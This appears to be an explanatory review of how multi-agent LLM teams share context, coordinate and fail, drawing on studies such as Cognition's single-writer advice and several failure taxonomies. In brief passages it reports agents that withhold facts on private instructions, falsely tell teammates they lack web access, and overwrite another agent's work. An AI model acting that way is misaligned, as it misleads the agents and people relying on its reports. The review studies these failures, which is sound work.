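A harness can keep the original text on disk for the agent to consult, but this did not consistently beat ordinary summaries on the benchmarks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The agent still has to realise that it should look, and some harnesses prompt it to. According to *Wait...what was I doing?*, after compaction Claude Code gives the agent a warning that the summary may be out of date and the location of the full transcript.

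### Whose message it is

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labeled as coming from the model itself, the user or the system. When several agents share a thread, the harness has to fit every agent's messages into these labels. It usually presents an agent's own messages as that agent's turns, and the other agents' messages as user text or tool results. Two agents may therefore receive the same messages under different labels.

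Many models use the labels poorly. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), researchers asked 25 models who had written the message just before the question. Only seven named themselves clearly more often when they had written the message than when the user or the system had. A model that can't tell who wrote a message may treat a teammate's promise as its own, or its own as somebody else's. Authorship could also affect how a model judges a message. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes tests of whether models rate the same action more favourably when it appears as their own earlier turn.

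### Different weights

Teams can also mix models from different companies. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models, each from a different developer, the question-and-answer part of 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers take questions from analysts. The models scored each call on 13 measures, including sentiment, clarity and political risk. Boustanifar and Mansouri gave every model the same definitions and instructions, and they set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness.

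The correlation between two models' rankings of the calls averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity. About a third of the variation in scores came from the models agreeing on which calls scored higher. Another third came from some models scoring higher than others throughout, and the rest came from particular models scoring particular calls unusually high or low.

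Two models can score a text differently even when both cite the same passage. On a call in November 2024, managers of the electronics retailer Best Buy discussed tariffs on imports. OpenAI's model gave the call 0.75 for political risk and cited the tariff discussion. Alibaba's model, Qwen, cited the same discussion but gave the call 0.00. The models differed on whether tariffs count as a political risk.

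Boustanifar and Mansouri chose these cheap models in November 2025. Newer, stronger models disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained. The models' confidence did not help identify doubtful scores, since pairs of models agreed slightly less often when both were confident.

Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed more about texts that people also disagreed about. Thirteen models and three doctoral students in political science classified 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. If a share *p* of the models answers yes to a text, the chance that two models picked at random give different answers is roughly 2*p*(1 − *p*). In the seven studies where the students agreed most, this figure averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three students gave the same answer and 0.250 for texts on which they differed.

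Boustanifar and Mansouri looked for a similar pattern, but calls that divided their models were not followed by more disagreement among financial analysts or by heavier trading. This conflicts less with Nakamura and colleagues' result than it may seem to, because the students answered the same question as the models, whereas the analysts were forecasting profits. Two analysts can agree about a company's earnings while disagreeing about how much integrity its managers displayed. A numerical scale also adds a source of disagreement, because two models that both detect some political risk may still score it differently, for example at 0.3 and 0.6.

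### Whether copies can tell that they share a context

Ahuja and colleagues used a picture game based on the board game *Dixit* to test whether models notice that they share a context. One player, the storyteller, picks a card and gives a clue, and the others try to identify the card. The storyteller scores only if some but not all of them succeed, so a good clue depends on something one listener knows and another doesn't.

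In one version, two copies of a model had the same ten short stories, and each knew the other had them. Their two opponents had none. The strongest models used the stories in their clues, and the share of their clues that everybody could guess fell by 30% to 50%. In one round, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a card with a turkey on it and alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, which only its partner understood.

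In another version, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the stories, but in some games neither knew that the other had them. Both could remember the previous three rounds, so each could have noticed that the other was alluding to the same stories. Ahuja and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had noticed this.

| Player | Knew that the other had the stories? | Clues that used a story | Signs of awareness |
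|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 83% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | no | 20% | 10% |

Gemini kept using the stories, though it showed little sign of knowing why that might work, and its average score as storyteller did not fall. GPT-5 mostly stopped using them, and its score fell from 4.8 to 1.2. Shared context can evidently help two agents coordinate even if neither realizes they share it. But the fifth step from the backup example is still missing, as it mostly was in the scratch-store experiment.

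The test was harder than it needed to be, because the prompt warned the uninformed players that the stories were obscure and that the others might not know them. It also paired two different models, so it did not show how copies of one model would do if they had to work out for themselves that they shared a context. Copies might do better, because each could recognise the kind of allusion it would have made itself, or they might do no better. Telling each agent what the others have in their contexts is safer than assuming that copies will do better.

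### How copies compare with people

Nakamura and colleagues also ran seven open-weight models ten times each on the same texts, with the same prompt and random sampling. Their figures allow a rough comparison between copies of one model and people, which their paper does not make. GPT-OSS-20B, the least stable of the seven, changed its answer at least once on about a fifth of the texts. If its ten runs had split five to five on every one of those texts, the most disagreement possible, two runs picked at random would disagree on about 11% of all texts. For Gemma 3 27B, the most stable, this upper limit is below 1%. Two different models from the group of thirteen disagreed on about 14% of texts, and two of the students on about 19%.

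Copies therefore differ less than different models do, and different models differ less than people, at least on yes-or-no questions about short texts. The students had no training for the task and could not discuss hard cases, so a practised team would agree more often than they did. The copies also had identical prompts, unlike members of most agent teams. Changing the prompt from deep reader to historian affected GPT-5's answers much more than resampling affected those of any of these models. Similarity can also be a disadvantage, because identical agents may choose the same branch name for their work, or a reviewer may miss a mistake it would have made itself.

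The remaining difference tends to appear where the text leaves a choice open. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer on 11% of the texts that the students agreed about and on 41% of those that divided them. Two other models showed the same pattern, and four showed no clear pattern. For six of the seven models, changing the prompt also changed more answers on the texts that divided the students.

More specific instructions can help people and models interpret a text the same way. Nakamura and colleagues clarified the definitions in one study's vague codebook and added rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the students. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

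Precise instructions don't ensure agreement if the models can't carry them out. Boustanifar and Mansouri's models agreed least, with a correlation of 0.23, on the measure with the most explicit rule, which was to count the specific terms in the call, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the number of words. The models were very bad at counting words, and replacing their word counts with the true ones raised the correlation to 0.47.

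In the release thread, the manager's phrase "when ready" could be read in different ways. Writing "after the backup finishes and build 312 passes the full suite" instead would have removed most of the ambiguity.

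## Parallel agents given the full record: Cognition's 2025 advice and its 2026 revision

A manager can rewrite a vague line only after noticing it, and building software involves many choices that nobody thinks to mention. In June 2025 Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, argued in the post *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that these unmentioned choices make parallel agents unreliable, even when every agent gets the full record. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, so Yan was also defending his company's design.

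### The Flappy Bird example

Yan's example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. A main agent splits the job in two and gives each half to a subagent, an agent it starts to do part of its work. One subagent builds the background, with the pipes and their hitboxes (the invisible shapes the game uses to detect collisions), and the other builds the bird. In the version in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, the first may produce something like the world of Super Mario, and the second a bird from a different game. Both subagents have followed their instructions, but the main agent has to combine two parts that don't fit.

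Also giving both subagents the original request for a Flappy Bird clone should rule out the Mario background. But a one-line request doesn't specify the drawing style, the size of the bird or how far it rises with each tap. In real work, the request is also only a small part of the main agent's information, because the agent has since read files, asked the user questions and received answers. Yan's first principle is therefore to share the full trace of the main agent's inputs and actions instead of single messages.

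With the full trace, both subagents have a record of everything that happened before they started, but each still has to make its own choices. One might draw flat pixel art while the other shades its bird, or one might measure speed per frame and the other per second. The trace doesn't include these choices because the subagents make them after the harness copies it. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

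The Flappy Bird example is a thought experiment, and it may be too easy for current models. Two copies of one model have both learned what the game looks like and might well settle on the same style. The argument is stronger where training supplies no common default. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Kimi Code, a commercial coding agent, was rebuilding a library of file utilities. One subagent wrote the permissions function to return an integer, but another wrote tests that required a string such as "755". The main agent had to reconcile this and similar mismatches, which caused nine failures in the first joint test run.

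### Why the record arrives too late

The second principle limits the first in two ways. A trace shows actions, so a reader has to infer the decisions behind them. The subagent that returned an integer, for example, probably never wrote that it had decided to use integers. A trace also cannot include a choice that another agent is making at the same time.

A small calculation, which is not Yan's, shows how far faster sharing can help. Suppose two agents start together and run for a time *T*. Each makes one choice that has to fit the other's, at a random moment in the run. Let δ be the delay between one agent making its choice and the other having read about it. If the two choices fall less than δ apart, neither agent can take the other's into account. For δ no longer than *T*, the probability of this is

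$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{\delta}{T}\right)^2$$

Faster sharing makes blind choices rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If the agents see each other's work only at the end, δ equals *T* and both always choose blind. If each agent's work takes a tenth of the run to reach the other, the probability that both choose blind falls to 19%. But with ten independent pairs of choices, the chance that this happens in at least one pair is still 88%. The failure rate would be lower, because blind choices may happen to match, particularly between copies of one model.

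Yan's 2025 solution was to run subagents in sequence. The second subagent starts after the first has finished and reads everything it did, so it can draw a bird that suits the existing pipes. Yan offered no measurements, but *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents using one such hand-off solved 54% of conflicting pairs of coding tasks, compared with 16% for agents working in parallel.

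Running the work in sequence is slower than running it in parallel, and the trace keeps growing until it no longer fits in the context window. Cognition trained a separate model to compress the history. Yan warned, according to jxnl.co, that this compression takes careful work, like any compaction.

### Searching in parallel

In the same month, Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* described a system that did run agents in parallel. A lead agent plans how to answer a research question and starts several subagents, which search at the same time, each in its own context. The lead agent then writes the answer from their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. Single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat,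 and the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many.

Anthropic measured this gain, but on its own unpublished test and without giving the single agent equal computation. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) point out in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* why the difference in computation matters: Anthropic also reported that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in its system's performance. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single-agent and multi-agent systems using equal numbers of thinking tokens, on questions that require combining several facts. Single agents matched or beat five multi-agent designs, unless their use of the context had deteriorated enough. This exception is important for long research jobs, where a single agent might have to keep every page it has read in its context.

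Early versions of Anthropic's system also duplicated work. The lead agent gave short instructions. When asked to research the semiconductor shortage, for example, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Teaching slides from UT Austin contrast a vague request with a better one. The vague request asks a subagent to find out what matters and be thorough. The better one asks for at most five claims from official sources, each with the source's address and a supporting passage, and tells the subagent to stop after three sources. Anthropic observed the duplication and the improvement while developing the system, but did not publish how often searches overlapped before and after the change.

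The fix settles choices before the subagents start, so it avoids the timing problem for any choice that the lead agent foresees. Unforeseen choices do less harm in search than in coding, where subagents may write incompatible versions of a function that cannot both go into the program. Two subagents that read the same page waste tokens, but a report can still use both sets of findings. The results in *When to Use Subagents* (2026) fit this explanation. General-purpose multi-agent methods did worse than a single agent on two coding benchmarks, while dividing the work appeared to help on research and everyday tasks.

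In coding, the gains from parallel subagents depend heavily on the task. Li and colleagues ran three commercial coding agents with and without them. Subagents raised the number of very long programming tasks that Claude Code solved from two to six out of 28, but lowered the number of short bug fixes it completed from 83 to 59 out of 100. Lyu and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex build whole programs from specifications. Subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by 1 to 5 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost, but a single agent did as well or better at equal cost.

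Clear boundaries can also create gaps, because a full description of every part can still omit the connections between them. In one of Lyu and colleagues' extra runs, Codex built an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent kept the core and assigned the nine standard libraries to subagents, one each. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's call stack, the list of functions currently running, but no agent had provided it. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed, 69 depended on that access. With only one run per arrangement, this result is weak evidence of how often such gaps occur.

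### One agent writes

Cognition revised its advice in April 2026. It no longer rejects multi-agent systems outright, but it keeps a single-writer rule, in which one agent makes the changes while others read or review. Yan had explained much of the thinking in an interview recorded shortly before, Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*. He thought multi-agent systems had been "not at all possible" a year earlier, but he was now more hopeful because Devin sometimes told him he was wrong. Two agents that have seen different things can work out which is right only if neither simply gives in, and the GPT-4o agents in PARLEY sometimes gave in.

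According to Yan, the simplest arrangement that works is a subagent that only reads. For example, it searches the code and returns an answer, and the text it read stays out of the main agent's context. Yan says this is more like a tool call than a conversation between colleagues. In another arrangement, one Devin divides a job among several others, each with its own machine and a fairly isolated part of the work. Cognition also let Devins message one another freely and start new Devins, which Yan called "really chaotic".

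The single-writer rule deals with the timing problem by having one agent make the decisions. A reader's report changes nothing until the writer acts on it, and the writer then has its own earlier choices in context, so those choices no longer have to reach another agent through the record in time. Two readers can still return contradictory answers, and the writer then has to choose between them without having seen what they saw.

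The managed Devins do write code, so for them the rule can hold only within each part of the job. One agent makes all the choices within a part, but a gap like the one in the Lua interpreter could still occur between two parts.

Yan reported no success rates for any of these arrangements. The best measured support for restricting who writes comes from Li and colleagues, who read the logs of 1,062 runs with parallel subagents enabled and identified 804 coordination problems. In 26.5% of these problems, agents changed the same or related files without coordinating. In one Codex run, the main agent had already written and built a program when a subagent replaced its main file with a differently organised version. The main agent had to reconcile the two versions before the final program passed its test.

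Cognition also tried going without review on products it expected to ship, letting agents build on one another's work and merging every change automatically. With the best models of December 2025, the team could work this way for about two weeks before it preferred to start again. By then, changing the colour of one button meant finding about ten separate implementations of it, one in a slightly different shade. Yan didn't say how many times Cognition tried this or how a reviewed project fared over the same period. Still, later agents could have opened the code that contained the existing buttons, so having the full record available evidently did not stop them from building another.

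### What a reviewer should see

Yan's first principle would give a reviewer the writer's full trace. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), published the same month as Cognition's revision, instead recommends a reviewer that has not seen the earlier discussion and can read the code but not change it. For writing, Anthropic agrees with Yan that edits to the same file and steps that depend on one another belong in one context.

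The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. Agents that build parts of one program need the trace because their choices have to fit together. A reviewer only looks for mistakes, and the writer's trace contains the reasoning that led to them. Anthropic presents this as practical guidance and gives no measurements.

Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of a fresh context, though on agents that continued a program instead of reviewing it. After a single agent had worked for 8 to 12 hours, they either resumed its session or started a new one on the same code. The new session made faster progress over the first hour in all six comparisons. In one comparison, the resumed agent's notes listed syntax highlighting as the only unfinished item, and the agent checked nothing else during that hour. After another six hours, its test results had not changed. The new sessions read the notes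 and the manual, tried a wide range of options, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. In the other five comparisons, the resumed and new sessions ended with similar results. An old context can narrow what an agent checks, but often this only delays its progress.

Leaving everything out can also cause mistakes. Suppose the user told the writer in passing to drop support for an old file format. A reviewer that has only the code and the original request will report the missing format as a bug. It makes sense to give the reviewer the user's instructions, including later changes, but not the writer's reasoning. The writer can then compare the reviewer's findings with its own context. Yan's point about pushing back applies here too, since a writer that accepts every finding would restore the old format. A fresh context does not necessarily make a reviewer more independent, because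 the reviewer may have the same weights as the writer.

A second agent may also find errors simply because it adds more checking. On hard tasks where an agent could run the original program and compare results, Lyu and colleagues gave a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent a one-sentence instruction to examine that program thoroughly first. Its score rose by 6.7 points on average, compared with 8.8 points for using subagents. The instruction increased the cost by 50%, while subagents increased it by 275%. Both helped less with the later GPT-6.1 Sol, which already checked its work for longer without the instruction.

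### Writing decisions down

If implicit decisions cause the conflicts, agents can try to make those decisions explicit. Squad, a Microsoft project for running teams of agents on a code repository, does this with a file called decisions.md. Microsoft's *Disposable agents, durable memory* explains that every agent reads the file before it starts and, if it makes a decision that others should know about, puts a note in an inbox folder afterwards. A separate step, called the Scribe, merges the notes into the file. Each entry gives the decision and the reason for it, so later agents don't have to infer either from the code.

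Squad added its inbox because agents used to write entries directly to shared files, and they corrupted the text when several wrote at nearly the same time. Each change was reasonable alone, and Git, the version-control program that stores the files, did not always flag a conflict. For some files, Squad now has Git keep the lines from both sides. This prevents lost entries, but it can also preserve contradictory decisions.

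The routine has the same timing problem as a full trace. Agents read the file before they work and write to it afterwards, so two agents that start together can't see each other's entries while they work. In the Flappy Bird example, a decision log would help a third agent that adds the score display the next day, but not the two that are drawing the pipes and the bird.

A log also contains only what an agent recognised as a decision and considered worth telling the others. An agent that adds a button is unlikely to record that it decided against reusing an existing one. An entry may also have no effect even when it is loaded. The instructions for Squad's coordinating agent once grew past 2,000 lines, and the agent sometimes did work it should have assigned because the rule about assigning work was buried. Shortening a log can remove the reason for a decision while keeping the decision. Microsoft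 describes the resulting errors as damaging because they look thoughtful, since the agent takes a sensible next step from an incomplete premise.

Most of this is what Squad's developers observed while using it. They report one benchmark, in which loading memory more selectively cut the text in an agent's context from 3,540 to 1,601 bytes without losing any of the items the test looked for. Both amounts are small, and the test didn't measure whether agents that read the text made compatible choices.

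Squad enforces some rules in code instead of relying on agents to read them. A check that runs before each action can block an agent from writing outside its assigned folders, or stop the author of a rejected file from editing it again. Such checks can enforce the single-writer rule even on an agent that has overlooked it. They work only for rules about who may change what, so two agents that stay within their permitted folders can still write incompatible code, with one using an integer where the other uses a string.

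## What the logs of agent teams show

Cognition and Microsoft described problems that they had noticed in their own products, which can't show how common each problem is elsewhere. Several research groups have tried to find out by collecting the logs of many agent teams and labelling what went wrong in each. The best-known collection comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

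A trace is the log of one run. Six annotators read 150 traces closely, noted what had gone wrong without starting from a fixed list, and grouped their notes into 14 failure modes. Annotators then labelled traces separately, compared the results and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 then labelled far more traces than people could have read, and its labels agreed with the human ones at 0.77. The public dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks (software packages for building agent teams). Each trace has a yes or no label for each of the 14 modes.

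The modes fall into three categories. In the latest version of the paper, system design problems account for 44.2% of the labels, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and poor checking of the result for 23.5%. These shares add up to 100%, so they are proportions of labels, not runs. They depend on which traces are in the collection. An earlier version, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes, put misalignment at 36.9%.

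Six of the modes bear directly on what agents do with a common record:

| Failure mode | What the agent does | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | Does finished work again | 15.7% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | Acts differently from what its own reasoning concluded | 13.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | Goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| Loss of conversation history | Falls back to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8% |
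| Ignored input | Disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| Information withholding | Fails to pass on something another agent needs | 0.85% |

### A login that kept failing

One of the traces that Cemri and colleagues discuss comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A supervisor agent directs other agents that each operate one app. The exchange with the phone agent goes roughly like this:

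1. The supervisor asks the phone agent to retrieve some contact information and gives it an email address to use as the username.
2. The phone agent reads the documentation for the login function, which says that the username has to be a phone number.
3. The phone agent tries to log in with the email address anyway.
4. The app rejects the login.
5. The phone agent doesn't tell the supervisor which kind of username the app requires, and the supervisor doesn't ask.
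6. More login attempts fail in the same way, and the team never completes the task.

The decisive fact is at line 2 of the team's logs, where anyone reading the full trace afterwards can see it. In terms of the five steps from the backup example, the phone agent got as far as having the text in its context, because it had just opened the documentation, but it did not connect the text to its own next action. The supervisor never had the text in its context.

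Cemri and colleagues use the trace as an example of withheld information. Line 5 also fits the definition of failing to ask for clarification, line 3 looks like a mismatch between what the agent had learned and what it did, and line 6 repeats a step. One misunderstanding can therefore produce several labels, which is one reason the shares in the table can't be read as counts of separate mistakes.

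Two other traces in the paper are simpler. In one, an agent on a team solving a math problem about a painter saw another agent's correct answer but did not use it. In the other, an agent found the fix for a bug in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, but did not share it.

### Missing information and unused information

Sharing a transcript can help only when an agent lacks information that another agent has. It doesn't help an agent that already has the information in its context but doesn't use it, like the one in the painter trace. The taxonomy only partly shows whether agents more often lack information or fail to use what they have.

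Two of the six labels establish by definition whether an agent had the relevant information. An agent must have received another's input to ignore it, and it lacks any information that another agent withheld. Ignored input is more than twice as common as withheld information, at 1.9% of all labels against 0.85%, but together they make up less than 3%. Counting reasoning-action mismatches as unused information would raise that category's share to 15.1%, but in most of those cases the agent failed to act on its own reasoning, which a shared transcript might not contain.

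The other three modes, with 25.3% of the labels, could occur because an agent lacks information or because it fails to use information it has. An agent that repeats a step may have lost the record of doing it, or may still have the record in its context. The lost history mode includes both a harness that cuts text off unexpectedly and an agent that disregards recent messages. An agent that fails to ask for clarification may lack the information it needs, or may have overlooked an answer that was already there.

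To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need the exact input that the harness gave the model at each call, which may differ from the team's log. They could then restart a run just before the mistake, add or repeat the relevant line, and see whether the agent acted differently.

Even then, whether information was missing or unused depends on which agent's context one looks at. The phone agent had the username format but didn't use it, while the supervisor did not have it. This is probably normal when agents pass work along, because an agent tends to leave whatever it overlooked out of its message to the next agent.

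### Attempted repairs and old models

Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on two of the frameworks, including ChatDev, which simulates a small software company with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The first repair rewrote the role descriptions so that only an agent with the proper authority could end a discussion. The second replaced a single pass through the work with a loop that ran until a senior agent judged the reviews satisfactory or the loop reached a limit. ChatDev originally succeeded on 8 of 32 programming tasks, compared with 11 with the new role descriptions and 13 with the loop.

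The other framework was AG2, which solved school mathematics problems. A clearer prompt with a section on verifying the answer raised its accuracy from roughly 85% to 90%. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised accuracy about as much with GPT-4o, but by less than one percentage point with the older GPT-4.

The improvement in ChatDev could be due to chance, because there were only 32 tasks. Most of the changes also concerned authority and verification rather than what information each agent had. The results suggest that a better-organised team makes somewhat fewer mistakes, but they don't show whether agents would do better if they used each other's messages properly.

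The traces come from older models such as GPT-4o, released in 2024, and CodeLlama, released in 2023, so some of the failures probably don't happen with current models. The taxonomy's labels have been easier to reuse than the percentages. In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with IBM Research to apply the taxonomy to runs on ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks, to supplement the benchmark's single success rate with a profile of the failures.

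### Debates in which every agent sees every answer

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a taxonomy based on debates, where agents come closest to having the same record. Three, five or seven agents answer a question separately in the first round. In later rounds, each agent sees the others' previous answers, explanations and stated confidence, and can revise its own answer. A debate ends when the agents agree or after five rounds. If they still disagree, a moderator usually chooses the answer.

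The questions covered medicine, finance, coding, ethics and other subjects. The agents were open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. A language model summarised these failed debates and sorted the problems into categories, which the researchers then refined.

Their main result is that 94.9% of the failed debates contained a failure of recovery or correction. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the category covers any debate in which an error, a disagreement or a chance of correction appears and the group does not reach the better-supported answer. Almost any debate that continues past the first round and ends with a wrong answer fits that description.

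The narrower labels are more informative about missing and unused information. The label for a useful correction or warning that agents did not use applied to 494 failed debates, about 15%. The label for poor information sharing applied to only 29, or 0.9%, as one would expect when the setup itself shows every agent's answer to the others. But a third label, with 300 debates, does not separate unused information from unshared information, because it covers tool results and evidence that agents either ignored or did not share.

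Pitre and colleagues calculated some of their results from the agents' answers alone, without relying on anyone's labels. In 13.5% of debates, at least one agent outside the initial majority began with the correct answer but the group ended up wrong. In 5.8%, the group adopted such an agent's correct answer. Larger groups did worse by this measure. With three agents, the group ended up wrong despite a correct minority in 11.4% of debates and adopted the minority's correct answer in 7.9%. With seven agents, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%. Every agent could see the correct answer in these debates, at least after the first round.

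Missing information still mattered a great deal. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, Pitre and colleagues compared teams that could retrieve evidence with teams that had only the question. Retrieval lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Using seven agents instead of three did not significantly reduce failures, and giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Researchers who build a taxonomy from agents' messages will tend to attribute failures to the discussion, even when the most effective remedy is to give the agents evidence.

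Pitre and colleagues also suggest that teams whose agents all use the same model share blind spots and leave wrong assumptions unchallenged. But they tested same-model and mixed teams on different questions, so their evidence for this is weak.

### Agents that have only messages in common

The second taxonomy from October, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), covers the opposite arrangement. Every agent works for its own person or organisation and runs on its own isolated machine, with private documents, tools and instructions. The agents share no text except their messages. The study identifies 20 failure modes across more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, with recent models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

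In the legal scenarios, a lead agent prepares a document with help from specialists who hold some of the files and are listed in a directory it can search. Whether the lead contacted them depended mostly on whether the wording of the task named the documents they held. One lead agent in an antitrust case contacted nobody and listed an expert's report as "not reviewed because not provided", although a specialist in the directory had it. In a zoning case, the lead's memo scored 0.91 out of 1 even though the lead wrote that nobody had supplied the text of the local ordinance, which was on the only other agent's machine.

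In these two cases, one message would probably have supplied the missing information. In another scenario, a coordinating agent received the information it needed but did not pass it on. It was handling a customer's request for a discount and asked the legal specialist whether a review existed. The specialist sent the record, which approved the discount on conditions, including a 7% limit on price increases at renewal. The agent that kept the customer database never received the record from the coordinator, so the database lacked the approved terms at the end of the run.

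Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. In one run, several agents had web access, and the coordinator asked two of them to find a recent football result. The coordinator then praised the agreement among four news outlets without having opened any of them. The result was correct. In another run, however, an agent with web access concluded that it had none, because its built-in browsing tool was blocked and it did not try the command line. It told the others, and its team scored zero.

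Part of this result follows from the design, because agents often could not open the documents behind a claim when these were on somebody else's machine. They could have asked for a passage or a copy, though, and in the football example the coordinator could simply have looked. Shekkizhar and colleagues say their claims are about which failures occur, not how often. Automated tagging found most of the failures.

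These agents also did not always have the same interests. Some had private instructions to hide facts, so an agent that withheld a message may have been obeying its owner rather than misunderstanding something. The study is therefore less useful for judging teams with one goal, except for its cooperative scenarios, which include the legal and discount examples.

### Following a marked string

Experimenters don't need labels if they decide in advance which piece of information matters. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, May 2026) contains 900 tasks that work this way. About a quarter of them plant a unique string, such as the name of a data source, in one agent's context, then use exact matching to check how far it travels through the team. Other tasks plant a false fact, or a rule that the other agents press the target agent to break.

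The four models were all small and included Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the string travelled 94% of the possible distance in teams using Qwen and 63% in teams using Llama. Team layout, meaning who passes messages to whom, explained between 7% and 40% of the variance in how far the string travelled, which is comparable to the effect of choosing a different model.

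Agents dropped strings most often when combining messages from several branches of a team. In Mazumder and colleagues' example, a configuration agent passes on the name of a verified software image, the packaged program that the team intends to run. A security agent, working from different information, names another image. The agent that combines the two messages writes a complete and valid deployment file without the verified image. It had both messages in its context, so this was unused information, but anyone who receives only the deployment file can't tell that there was a choice.

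The measure counts an agent that paraphrases the planted string as having lost the information, even though the agent kept it. Each task also came with the layout that suited it, so the tasks may explain some of the apparent effect of layout, although Mazumder and colleagues compared sets of tasks balanced for subject and difficulty. Still, the measure did not depend on anyone's judgment of why a run failed.

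### How much a label can establish

Someone reading the log of a failed run already knows that it failed and will look for a moment when it could have gone better. In a team of agents, there is nearly always a message that one of them could have answered differently. Showing that such a moment caused the failure requires at least showing that similar moments are rarer in successful runs.

Cemri and colleagues found failure modes in successful runs as well as failed ones. Pitre and colleagues took 500 debates that ended correctly and had a model list any errors without telling it the outcome. The model listed at least one error in 91.2% of them. Premature consensus, in which agents agree without checking the answer independently, appeared in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones.

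The labelling procedures differed between the two groups, which weakens the comparison as evidence against premature consensus. Only the prompt for the failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong. Elsewhere in the same paper, Pitre and colleagues used 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question. A model labelled all of them without knowing the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split nearly evenly between the correct and the incorrect ones.

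The two comparisons also differed in other ways, including the labelling model, the exact definition and the choice of questions. Hard questions may cause both hasty agreement and wrong answers, and comparing debates on the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Whatever the reason, the large difference did not appear in the fairer comparison, so the 71% figure is not good evidence of how much harm premature consensus does.

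The label "inter-agent misalignment" also covers cases in which no agent misjudged another. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched the traces with this label for ones they could turn into test questions about what another agent knew. They set aside 258 traces from AG2 because the assistant's partner was only a program that ran code and had no knowledge or beliefs to misjudge. They based this decision on a sample of eight traces, all of which had this kind of partner.

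Of 242 traces examined from other frameworks, 39 contained a clear question and answer. In one, an agent that operated a music app asked for an access token, and the supervisor kept offering it account passwords instead. In a less clear case, an agent built a graphical program although the task called for a text-based one, but the framework's settings also included an instruction to design a graphical interface.

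The figure of 39 is a low estimate of how many of these failures involved one agent misjudging another, because Ishfaq and Melo also rejected traces without enough evidence for a definite answer. In the MetaGPT framework, 28 of 53 traces from GPT-4o were usable, compared with none of 86 from CodeLlama. Many of the CodeLlama runs consisted of repeated prompts and circular exchanges. These agents were barely producing sensible messages, so it is hard to say that they misunderstood each other.

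Using a model to apply the labels adds another problem, which is worst for rare failure modes. Suppose that a mode occurs in a share *p* of runs. The labelling model detects it with probability *s* when it is there and reports it with probability *f* when it isn't. The share of its positive labels that are false is then

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + sp}$$

If *s* is 80% and *f* is 3%, which are invented but plausible values, about 13% of the labels are false for a mode that occurs in a fifth of runs, and about 65% are false for a mode that occurs in one run in fifty. The agreement of 0.77 between o1 and the human annotators is an overall figure, so it doesn't guarantee that most labels for something as rare as withheld information are right.

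A labelling model can also label the same debate differently on a second run. When Pitre and colleagues labelled the same debates twice for premature consensus, with nearly identical definitions, the two runs agreed on 81% of them, or 0.62 on the scale that Cemri and colleagues used. Pitre and colleagues' human annotators broadly supported the automatic labels on a sample of 200 debates, but they too were looking at debates that had failed.

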